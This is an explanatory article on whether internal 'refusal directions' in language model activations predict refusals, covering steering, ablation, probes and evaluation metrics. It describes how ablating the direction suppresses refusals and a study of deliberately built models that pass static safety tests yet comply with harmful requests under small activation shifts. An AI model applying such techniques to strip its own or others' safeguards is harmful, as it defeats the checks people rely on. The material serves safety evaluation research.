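# Do Internal Refusal Directions Predict Whether Language Models Refuse? How to Test It Across Models

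## Refusal directions and the three things they might predict

A refusal direction is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that researchers have linked to the model declining requests. Developers train chat models to answer ordinary questions and turn down harmful ones. This training is usually checked by sending the model a list of harmful requests and counting how many it declines. With openly released models, researchers can also record the model's internal state as it finishes reading a request, reduce that state to a single number, and compare the number with the reply that follows. Whether the number predicts refusals depends a good deal on what "predicts" means, and published work uses that word, or similar ones, for at least three different claims.

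### Layers, token positions and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as a running sum. It starts as a stored code for the token, called the embedding, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Both parts read the vector and add their result to it. In symbols, for layer $l$,

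$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

The vector $x$ is called the residual stream, and its value for a particular prompt, layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Researchers therefore have to specify a layer and a position for any measurement. The template that wraps each request to a chat model puts a few fixed tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. Those positions are a natural place to measure because the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply.

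### From two averages to a direction

The standard recipe comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

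Here $r$ is the difference-in-means vector and $\hat r$ is the same vector rescaled to length 1, so that it records only a direction.

Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of thousands, and the mean activation was (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives (2, 0), and dividing by its length, 2, gives the unit direction (1, 0). On average, the two groups differ only in the first coordinate.

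The projection of an activation is its extent along the direction, $\hat r \cdot x$, which is computed by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. A new prompt with activation (2.4, 0.7) has projection 2.4 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 2.4. This number means little until it is compared with the projections of the two averages, which are 3 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones. The new prompt is 70% of the way from the harmless average to the harmful one. The second coordinate has no effect on the projection, whatever it encodes.

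Projection leaves the model alone. Two further operations change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the vector,

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$ the harmless average (1, 1) lands exactly on the harmful average (3, 1), and the new prompt moves to (4.4, 0.7), well past it. Directional ablation removes the component along the direction:

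$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

The new prompt becomes (0, 0.7), and both averages become (0, 1), so the average difference between the groups disappears.

Ablation sets the component to zero, which is an odd choice because harmless prompts in the example sit at 1. It therefore pushes every prompt past the harmless average, into a region that ordinary prompts may never reach. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that typical activations often lie far from the origin, so a component of zero need not mean that the concept is absent. Setting the component to its harmless average instead would move the new prompt to (1, 0.7). In one recurrent model that they tried, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, plain ablation reduced the output to nonsense. A garbled reply contains no refusal, so a careless count would record it as a success for the direction.

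### What Arditi and colleagues found

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. When the researchers ablated the direction at every layer and position, the models refused less often and gave unsafe replies. The researchers also added the vector at a single layer and tested the models on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The models began to refuse requests they normally answered. For example, the steered Gemma 7B said it could not list three benefits of yoga because yoga may be dangerous.

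Using one vector per model to both reduce and increase refusal is a strong result, and because it held across 13 models, it became the starting point for most later work. Two features of the design limit what it shows about prediction. First, the method yields one candidate vector for every combination of layer and template position, and the researchers chose the one that best controlled refusal when they intervened with it on a separate validation set. (The test instructions did not overlap with this set, so the result is not circular.) Second, they filtered their data so that the model was likely to refuse the harmful instructions and answer the harmless ones. In such data, "harmful" and "refused" describe the same prompts, so a direction that tracks one will appear to track the other. The researchers describe the paper as an existence proof, call "refusal direction" a functional name,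 and acknowledge that the vectors may represent something like "harm" or "danger".

Later work found more than one relevant direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) finds geometrically distinct directions for 11 sets of refusal-related prompts. The difference-in-means recipe is still in use, for example in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026). Reasoning models add a newer complication because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. According to *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), the residual stream and the written reasoning jointly carry the refusal in these models, and steering is only partly effective when the chain of thought is held fixed. An activation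 recorded before the reasoning begins can therefore miss what the reasoning contributes.

### Refusal rate, attack success rate and correlation

Three rates describe how a model behaves. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. On harmless requests, this is called the over-refusal rate. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which a judge, usually another language model, decides that the reply complied. The term comes from research on adversarial prompts, but evaluators also use it for plain requests. Refusal rate and ASR need not add up to 100%, because a model can open with "I cannot" and then supply the material anyway, or it can reply with something harmless without refusing.

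A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship across a set of items. It ranges from −1 (a perfect line, with one falling as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect line, with both rising together). The items can be prompts or models, and a coefficient computed across prompts is no evidence about the correlation across models, or vice versa.

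### Three claims in one phrase

The first claim, at the prompt level, is that within a single model, the requests with larger projections are the ones the model refuses. The evidence comes from comparing prompts without changing the activations. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a larger projection than a randomly chosen answered one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ordering.

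Arditi and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence of this kind. They took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B refused and measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the direction, which is the projection divided by the activation's length (for the prompt at (2.4, 0.7), 2.4 / 2.5 = 0.96). The similarity was high, but it dropped to about the level of harmless instructions when they appended a string known to make the model comply. It stayed high with a random string of the same length. The request was still harmful and only the reply had changed, which suggests that the signal follows the decision more than the topic. But this evidence comes from one model and one string, and the string may have worked by hiding the request's content from the rest of the model.

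The intervention claim is that changing the signal causes refusals to change. Testing it means comparing the same prompts with and without the change, which is mainly what the 13-model study did. A successful intervention does not establish the prompt-level claim. Steering adds the same amount to every prompt's projection at the layer where it acts, so the prompts keep their order there, and it can raise refusals even if the natural differences between prompts carry no information about refusal. Joad and colleagues saw something similar when they steered along their 11 directions. Whichever direction they used, refusals of harmful and benign requests rose together.

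The reverse gap is better documented, though mostly for behaviours other than the refusal of harmful requests. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. A linear classifier on the activations separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onward. Adding the difference-in-means vector for the same distinction did not make the model more cautious, and the model fabricated more. Many of the fake names look fake, which makes them easy to separate, and the model is small, but these limitations do not easily explain the failure of control. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, the direction that best separated the cases raised the behavioural score only from 0.132 to 0.156, while another direction raised it to 0.530.

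There is a statistical reason to expect such gaps. Suppose the group averages are again (3, 1) and (1, 1), and that within each group both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, but it is correlated with the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first therefore cancels much of that noise and increases the distance between the group averages from 2 standard deviations to about 3.3. The best direction for telling the groups apart is thus proportional to (1, −0.8), while the step from the harmless average to the harmful one still points along (1, 0).

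Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three current open models, with steering strengths set so that each direction disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that steered best was either the difference in means or closer to it than the direction that detected the concept best. They studied truthfulness and sentiment, so the result is only a warning that the same might hold for refusal.

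The cross-model claim is that models with a stronger signal refuse more. Each model is one data point, with one average projection and one refusal rate, however many prompts were used to compute them. An evaluator would need this claim to be true to rank models by their activations, but it can be false even when the other two are true. As an example, suppose three invented models each receive the same five harmful requests, and each refuses whenever the projection exceeds its own fixed threshold.

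| Invented model | Projections of the five requests | Threshold | Mean projection | Refusal rate | Rate after adding 1 | Rate after subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 1.4, 2.5, 3.2, 3.6 | 2 | 2.3 | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 4.0, 4.8, 5.5, 6.4, 7.3 | 6 | 5.6 | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| C | 7.5, 8.3, 8.9, 9.6, 10.2 | 10 | 8.9 | 20% | 40% | 0% |

Within each of the three models, the projection perfectly separates refused requests from answered ones (AUROC = 1). Increasing the projection makes each model refuse more, and decreasing it makes each refuse less. Across the models, however, the correlation between mean projection and refusal rate is −1, so the model with the highest mean projection refuses least.

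The problem is that the thresholds can't be determined from the projections alone. Dividing each mean by its model's threshold gives 1.15, 0.93 and 0.89, which puts the models in the right order, but finding each threshold required first observing the model's refusals. Real models also differ in scale. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-group variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model, so raw projections from the two are not in comparable units.

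Cosine similarity removes differences in scale between models, but their refusal thresholds can still differ. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured cosine similarity on harmful requests, using a separate refusal direction for each model family. The Llama variant Lexi-Uncensored-V2 had an average similarity of 0.064 and an ASR of 93.9%, while the official Gemma release had a lower average similarity, 0.037, and an ASR of 23%.

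## Why test internal signals and behaviour together

In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the model with the higher average similarity to its refusal direction complied far more often. Refusal counts also have limits, even if this mismatch might reasonably lead an evaluator to ignore activations and use only those counts. They cover only the prompts tested and don't measure how close the model came to answering those prompts.

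### What a refusal rate leaves out

Suppose two more invented models, D and E, refuse a request when its projection exceeds 2 and answer it otherwise. On five harmful requests, model D's projections range from 3.0 to 3.8, and model E's range from 2.1 to 2.4. Both models refuse all five, so they get the same benchmark score. If every projection then falls by 0.5, model D still refuses all five requests, but model E answers all of them.

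Longer prompt lists help, but they can still miss a model's worst behaviour. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the worst behaviour an evaluator finds with prompts is a lower bound on the worst the model can produce. Evaluators can't try every prompt, because there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

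A refusal rate also doesn't show why a model failed to refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests written in encoded form, describes two possible causes. The encoding may have damaged the model's ability to recognise harm, in which case more or better safety data might help. Or the model may still recognise the harm but fail to act on it, in which case the link between recognition and refusal needs repair. The refusal rate is the same in both cases. The researchers tried to tell them apart with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, but withdrew that attempt because the probe was not reliable enough.

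### What an internal score leaves out

Looking only at activations has the opposite problem. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each pair consisted of a base model and its instruct version, which developers had trained further to chat and to refuse. The researchers measured recognition of harm and support for refusal separately.

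For recognition, they trained linear probes to tell harmful from harmless prompts, using the vectors that the attention and MLP parts add to the residual stream. For refusal, they converted the residual stream $h$ into scores $z(h)$ for every possible next token and compared two sets of tokens:

$$\text{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

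The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains tokens typical of refusals, and $\mathcal{C}$ contains tokens typical of compliance. A higher value means the activation favours starting a refusal. An MLP's contribution is the value just after it adds its vector minus the value just before. Subtracting the MLP's average contribution on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones shows whether it responds to harm in particular.

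Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and further training did not systematically make it easier to detect. But the MLPs' combined contribution to refusal rose in all 18 pairs. To check that the MLPs had not just started writing more strongly in every direction, the researchers compared refusal tokens with 16 matched sets of other tokens. The ratio rose from 1.10 in the base models, close to no preference, to 4.20 in the instruct models. They measured the instruct models inside a chat template and the base models without one, which weakens the comparison, but the increase persisted in all six pairs they retested on identical input.

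A high harmfulness score therefore cannot distinguish a model trained to refuse from the same model before that training. Combining the two readings is more informative. Some jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) weakened both recognition and the contribution to refusal, while others left recognition stronger and mainly weakened the contribution. These roughly match the two possibilities that refusal rates alone cannot distinguish.

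An accurate probe may have little to do with behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives three reasons: the probe may detect a feature that merely accompanies the concept, later layers may never use the information, and a sufficiently flexible probe can fit noise. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats probe accuracy as evidence that a concept can be decoded, and calls for separate evidence that the model uses that concept.

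Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap for one truth probe on Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many component features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only on the probe list and 1% for 16 random features. When they ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the difference shrank, with 12% of answers flipped for features high on both lists and 8.5% for those high only on the probe list. The probe's features therefore had some effect, but its weights were a poor guide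 to which features affected the answer.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies of model evaluation and safety. It recommends that researchers test whether an internal indicator is reliable, comparable across models and predictive of robust behaviour before anyone treats it as a safety metric.

### Three pairs that static tests could not separate

The most direct evidence for measuring both comes from *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares each of three small open chat models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, with a version trained to refuse normally but to stop refusing when its activations at one middle layer are shifted slightly. It calls these versions dissociated models because their outward behaviour does not reflect their internal robustness. It also uses an openly harmful version of each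 model as a reference for the other extreme.

The researchers first ran static tests, which observe a model without altering it. They gave each model 60 direct harmful requests, 15 harmful requests with simple jailbreak phrasing and 25 harmless requests. A separate classifier judged whether the replies to the harmful requests complied. For the internal test, the researchers trained a probe on each base model's activations to separate refusals from compliant replies, then applied it unchanged to the dissociated version.

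The next test used 100 harmful requests and a perturbation chosen to produce compliance. The perturbation's size was limited to 6% of the typical activation norm at the middle layer, and the control was a random perturbation with the same limit.

| Measurement | Gemma base | Gemma dissociated | Llama base | Llama dissociated | Qwen base | Qwen dissociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with direct harmful requests | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 13% | 5% |
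| Complied with jailbreak-wrapped requests | 7% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 20% | 27% |
| Declined harmless requests | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| Probe score, compliant replies minus refusals | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| Complied under the chosen perturbation | 3% | 54% | 9% | 86% | 48% | 82% |
| Complied under a random perturbation | 1% | 0% | 5% | 1% | 12% | 7% |

On direct requests, the dissociated models look at least as safe as their base models. The probe scores compliant replies near 1 and refusals near 0 in all six models, with an AUROC of almost exactly 1. An auditor who saw only these results would have no consistent reason to prefer the base models.

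The chosen perturbation distinguishes the dissociated model from its base in every pair. It produced harmful compliance on 54 to 86% of prompts in the dissociated models and 3 to 48% in the bases. The 95% intervals do not overlap for any pair. Qwen is the closest pair, with intervals of 38 to 58% for the base and 73 to 88% for the dissociated version. A paired test on the same prompts gave p ≤ 3 × 10⁻⁷ for each pair.

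Compliance under random perturbations never exceeded 12%, so the dissociated models are not simply fragile to any disturbance of that size. The 12% comes from the Qwen base, which complied with about the same share of direct requests without any perturbation. Steering gave similar results on 24 prompts. Pushing the dissociated Gemma model along one fixed direction at the middle layer raised compliance from 0 to 96%. The same push left the Gemma base at 0%, and a push of equal strength in a random direction left the dissociated model at 0%.

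In another experiment, the researchers copied the dissociated models' middle-layer activations into the unaltered base models, which then wrote the replies. Harmful compliance rose to 17% for Gemma, 55% for Llama and 43% for Qwen, compared with 0%, 2% and 13% when they copied in the base model's own activations. So even when a dissociated model was about to refuse, its activations could lead the base model to comply.

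### The Latent Vulnerability Score

Jiang and colleagues also wanted to measure how much safety a model loses for a push of a given size. For a prompt $x$ and a layer $\ell$, they define the Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS) as

$$\text{LVS}_\ell(x) = \frac{\left[S(y) - S(y')\right]_+}{\log\left(1 + \lVert \delta \rVert_2\right) + \xi}$$

Here $y$ is the model's ordinary reply to the prompt, and $y'$ is its reply under the perturbation $\delta$. A separate reward model gives each reply a harmlessness score $S$, which is higher for safer replies. The numerator is the drop in this score. The plus sign on the bracket turns negative values into zero, so a perturbation that makes the reply safer counts as no loss.

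In the denominator, $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$ is the length of the perturbation. Dividing by a function of this length gives a model a higher score if a smaller perturbation does the same damage. The logarithm compresses large differences in length so that a few very large perturbations do not dominate, and $\xi$, set to 0.0001, keeps the denominator away from zero. A model's overall score is the median across prompts.

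In an invented example, a reply's harmlessness falls from 2.0 to 0.5 under a perturbation of length 9. The LVS is the drop of 1.5 divided by about 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10), which gives 0.65. A model that already gives harmful answers might start at −1.0 and fall to −1.1 under the same perturbation. Its LVS would be 0.1 / 2.30, or about 0.04.

The second model is far more dangerous, but it scores near zero because it was already so unsafe that the perturbation could hardly make it worse. A low LVS can therefore mean either that the perturbation has little effect on a safe model or that the model was already harmful, and an evaluator needs the model's ordinary refusal rate to tell which. This is why Jiang and colleagues read the score together with the unperturbed replies.

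At the middle layer, the median LVS was 2.5 to 3.1 times as high in the dissociated models as in their base models. It rose from 0.22 to 0.56 for Gemma, from 0.23 to 0.71 for Llama, and from 0.08 to 0.22 for Qwen. The increase for Qwen is uncertain, however. When the researchers compared scores prompt by prompt, the estimated difference was 0.035, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.22, so it could be zero.

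The three base models also show why LVS should not be used to rank unrelated models. Qwen's base has the lowest score of the three, yet it was by far the easiest to push into compliance in the perturbation test. The two measurements used different size limits, so they are not strictly comparable. More generally, LVS depends on the scale of a model's activations, and the researchers compare it only between versions of the same architecture. It also depends on prompt length, because the perturbation covers every token position and so grows with the prompt.

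The reward model also makes errors. At the last layer of the dissociated Qwen model, LVS was zero, but the compliance classifier still labelled 25% of replies harmful. Jiang and colleagues rely on the classifier whenever they compare chosen and random perturbations.

### How far the constructed models support the argument

The researchers built these models to have the weakness that the interventions then revealed. The result, which they call an existence proof, shows that a model can pass static tests and still be easy to push into harmful compliance. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, and the researchers found nothing as pronounced in a small survey of released models. The three base models are also small by current standards. The researchers had already used the 100 prompts in the perturbation test to help choose which saved version of each dissociated model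 to keep. This may have inflated the differences somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a rise from 3% to 54%.

The finding that behaviour could not separate the pairs applies more to short, fixed prompt lists than to behavioural testing in general. Five of the 15 jailbreak-wrapped requests worked on the dissociated Llama model and none worked on its base. An exact paired test gives p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible when only five prompts change outcome. The researchers treat the difference as sampling variation, partly because the Gemma pair differed in the opposite direction. But when they ran a stronger behavioural test, an automated search for adversarial prompts, it did separate the Llama pair, succeeding on 52% of 25 requests for the dissociated model and 16% for the base.

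A static internal measure failed here, just as the behavioural ones did. The probe averaged activations over the tokens of a reply and learned to tell refusals from compliant replies. A model can represent that difference well however easy or hard it is to make it comply, so the probe's success on all six models is unsurprising and has little bearing on robustness.

A different measurement of the same unperturbed models gave a very different result. Jiang and colleagues took the activation at the last token of each harmful prompt and projected it onto the line from the base model's average activation to the openly harmful model's average. On a scale where the base model is 0 and the harmful model is 1, the dissociated models scored 0.98 or 0.99 at the middle layer, even on prompts they then refused. By the last layer, their scores had fallen back towards the base model's, to 0.10 for Gemma,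 0.41 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen.

So the information was present at a particular layer and position without any intervention. Finding it required the openly harmful version of each model, which an outside auditor would not normally have. The line also differs from an ordinary refusal direction, which comes from comparing harmful and harmless prompts within one model. It is still unknown whether projecting onto an ordinary refusal direction would have separated the pairs. But the experiment does show that an auditor can't assume a test is sensitive to hidden weaknesses just because it uses activations.

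### Observing and intervening

Recording a model's activations shows what information is present on ordinary prompts, while changing them shows what the model would do in a state that ordinary prompts may never produce. Neither method can replace the other. In a study of vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches between what probes can read and what affects the answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from some token positions where swapping the activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, swapping activations changed the answer at positions where probes recovered little about the count.

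An intervention result is therefore not a forecast of ordinary use. The Qwen base model complied with 48% of requests under the chosen perturbation, which is directly relevant to someone who has downloaded the model and can alter its activations, but someone who can only type prompts cannot apply that perturbation. Whether models that are vulnerable to internal changes are also vulnerable to prompts is an empirical question, and Che and colleagues offer some evidence on it. They tested 65 models trained to forget hazardous biology knowledge and found that the success of several kinds of internal intervention correlated with the success of prompt-based attacks. Most of the 65 were successive saved versions from eight training methods, so they are far from independent.

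The evidence is weaker for refusal. Che and colleagues tested nine models, eight tuned to refuse and one tuned to comply with everything, and found no clear correlation between the two kinds of attack. They attribute this to the small number of models. Every model in both groups derives from Llama 3 8B Instruct, so even the stronger result may not hold for other model families.

### Who can run these tests

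Measuring a projection requires access to the model's activations, and steering or ablation requires changing them while the model runs. Developers can do both with their own models, outside evaluators can if they negotiate access, and anyone with suitable hardware can if the model's weights are public. People who can use a model only through a service that returns text are limited to behavioural tests. Reading a projection takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate a reply.

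This unequal access affects comparisons between open and closed models. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that researchers can run tests on open weights that they cannot run through such a service, so an open model may have a longer list of known failures because it is easier to test, not because it is less safe. Closed developers may publish internal evaluations that nobody outside the company can repeat.

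## Choosing and estimating the internal measure

To turn a model's activations into a number, an evaluator has to choose which prompts to contrast, which token position and layer to read, and what units to report. Researchers make these choices differently, so two scores that are both called "refusal direction" can measure different things.

### Which prompts define the contrast

The usual contrast is between harmful and harmless prompts. In filtered data like that of Arditi and colleagues, it mixes harm with refusal.

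The alternative is to sort prompts by whether the model refused them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, subtracts the average activation of answered prompts from the average of refused ones. The difference also partly reflects harmfulness, because models refuse mostly harmful prompts. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and another is 1 when the model is about to refuse and 0 otherwise. If 90% of the refused prompts and 20% of the answered prompts are harmful, the averages are (0.9, 1) and (0.2, 0). Their difference, (0.7, 1), has a large harm component.

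Comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers would give (0, 1), or pure refusal. Comparing harmful and harmless requests that it answers would give (1, 0), or pure harm. Both contrasts need harmful requests that the model answers, and these are scarce in a model that refuses reliably. They may also be milder than the requests it refuses, so the groups being compared could differ in severity too.

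The direction can also reflect the topic of the prompts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines when Qwen3-1.7B declines a question because it doesn't know the answer. The difference between averages reflected the topic and recency of the questions, whereas a trained probe mostly reflected how the model was about to open its reply. Matched prompts reduce this problem. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) pairs a question about building an explosive device at home with one about building a birdhouse at home, so that most of the shared wording cancels in the subtraction.

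### Which token position to read

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the two signals are separate, and also shows why token position matters. It compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last template token before the reply in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The model has read the whole request at both positions, but the template tokens seem to matter for refusal. Without these tokens, refusals of harmful instructions fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2.

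At each position and layer, the researchers averaged the activations of refused harmful instructions and of accepted harmless ones. They then scored each test activation $h$ by which average it resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive score means the instruction is closer to the refused harmful group. Ordinary prompts can't show whether the grouping follows harm or refusal, because the two occur together. The researchers therefore looked at instructions that the model had handled wrongly.

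| Test instructions | Closer group at the last instruction token | Closer group at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the last instruction token group mainly by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the last template token group mainly by whether the model goes on to refuse. In Llama 2, the second pattern appears only in the later layers.

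Zhao and colleagues then took a harmfulness direction from the instruction token and a refusal direction from the template token, and steered with each. Both made Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. An increase in refusals was therefore not enough to distinguish the two directions.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful instructions, steering against the harmfulness direction produced "No", but steering against the refusal direction did not.

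This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm. The refusal direction's role is less clear, since a vector that merely favours negative words would also keep the answer at "No". The researchers also report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2, but they took the directions from different token positions, which might explain some of the difference. All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024.

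A score read at the instruction token may identify harmful requests well but fail to show which ones the model will answer. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, refusals fell but the harmfulness score hardly changed. They report similar results for the refusal representation, which is read at a later position, so reading there doesn't guarantee that a score will track changes in behaviour between models.

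Token position also varies between models within a single study. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B and the fifth from the end for Llama 3.1 8B. According to Joad and colleagues, the fifth token from the end in Llama 3 closes the user's message. The Llama score therefore comes from the start of the closing template and the Qwen score from its end, so the two scores may mix harmfulness and refusal differently.

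### Which layer to read

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) describes the common practice of computing a direction at every layer and keeping the one that best separates the two groups. Messenger does this for layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth. Zhao and colleagues instead average their harmfulness and refusal scores over all layers, and other researchers choose a layer by its steering effect.

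A projection at a late layer may predict refusals well because it comes close to measuring which word the model will say first. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, converted a final-layer refusal direction in a tuned Llama model into token scores. Words such as "sorry" and "regret" scored higher than "yes" and "sure". A middle-layer projection measures the refusal signal earlier, but later layers can still override that signal, as they did in the dissociated models that Jiang and colleagues built.

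The same relative depth can also correspond to different stages of processing in different models. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, activations began to group by refusal in the early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in the later layers of Llama 2. Reporting scores for all layers shows whether a result depends on the depth chosen.

### Projection, cosine or standardised separation

Projection and cosine similarity can rank prompts differently, because the cosine also depends on the activation's other components. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the activation (2.4, 0.7) had a cosine of 0.96 with the direction (1, 0). If its second coordinate rises to 3.2, the projection stays at 2.4 but the cosine falls to 0.6. A prompt can therefore have a lower cosine just because its activation has a larger component unrelated to refusal.

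There is still a good argument for cosine. Many models use RMSNorm to rescale each activation to a standard length before it enters a layer, so the layer's computation depends on the activation's direction but not its overall length.

Standardised separation describes a model on a set of prompts, not a single prompt. Messenger defines it as

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\bar p_{\text{harmful}} - \bar p_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

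where $\bar p$ is a group's average projection and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical standard deviation within the groups. If the averages are 3 and 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the separation is 4. For a single prompt, the corresponding score is its distance from the harmless average in the same units, so a projection of 2.4 becomes (2.4 − 1) / 0.5 = 2.8.

Like the harmfulness probes of Weng and colleagues, this score can be high before a model has learned to refuse. Messenger measured 5.29 for the base version of Gemma 2 9B and 4.66 for the instruction-tuned version. For Llama 3.1 8B, the tuned model scored higher, at 5.67 compared with 0.69 for the base.

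### How many refusal directions there are

All of these scores assume that one direction is enough. Researchers disagree about that, partly because they are counting different things.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* examines how many directions can control refusal. It uses optimisation, rather than subtracting averages, to find vectors that increase refusal when added and reduce it when ablated. A "cone" consists of several perpendicular vectors and every mixture of them with non-negative weights, and any direction in it should control refusal. The paper reports cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models tested. Control weakened as dimensions were added, and it weakened fastest in the smaller Qwen models.

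Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Ablating one direction of a perpendicular pair weakened the other in later layers. The researchers therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately met this criterion and still changed refusal far more than random vectors did.

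Joad and colleagues measured the cosines between their 11 directions in Gemma 2 9B. Most pairs had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and safety-related directions tended to resemble one another. The researchers estimated each direction from only 32 prompts per group, so some of the difference between directions is probably noise. If the sampling error in each estimated vector were as long as the true vector, two independent estimates of the same direction would have a cosine of about 0.5. The 0.4–0.6 range is therefore hard to interpret without repeated estimates for a single category, which they made where they had enough prompts.

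Steering raised refusals of harmful and benign prompts together, and most of the directions brought both above 90%. Differences between directions are hard to see when rates are this close to 100%, although the researchers report much the same trade-off at weaker steering strengths. Ablation was more informative, because removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30–50% on other kinds of request, such as incomplete ones or those beyond the model's abilities.

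Son and colleagues controlled the prompts more tightly by writing 213 sets of four similar requests. In each set, one request concerns something fictional or unknowable, another concerns something real but sensitive, and the other two are lightly edited versions of these that the model can properly answer. Subtracting the activations for the answerable versions from those for the originals gives one direction for knowledge-based refusals and one for safety-based refusals. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. With a cosine of 0.75, each unit vector has a component of 0.94 along the line midway between them and 0.35 perpendicular to it, so most of the signal is shared.

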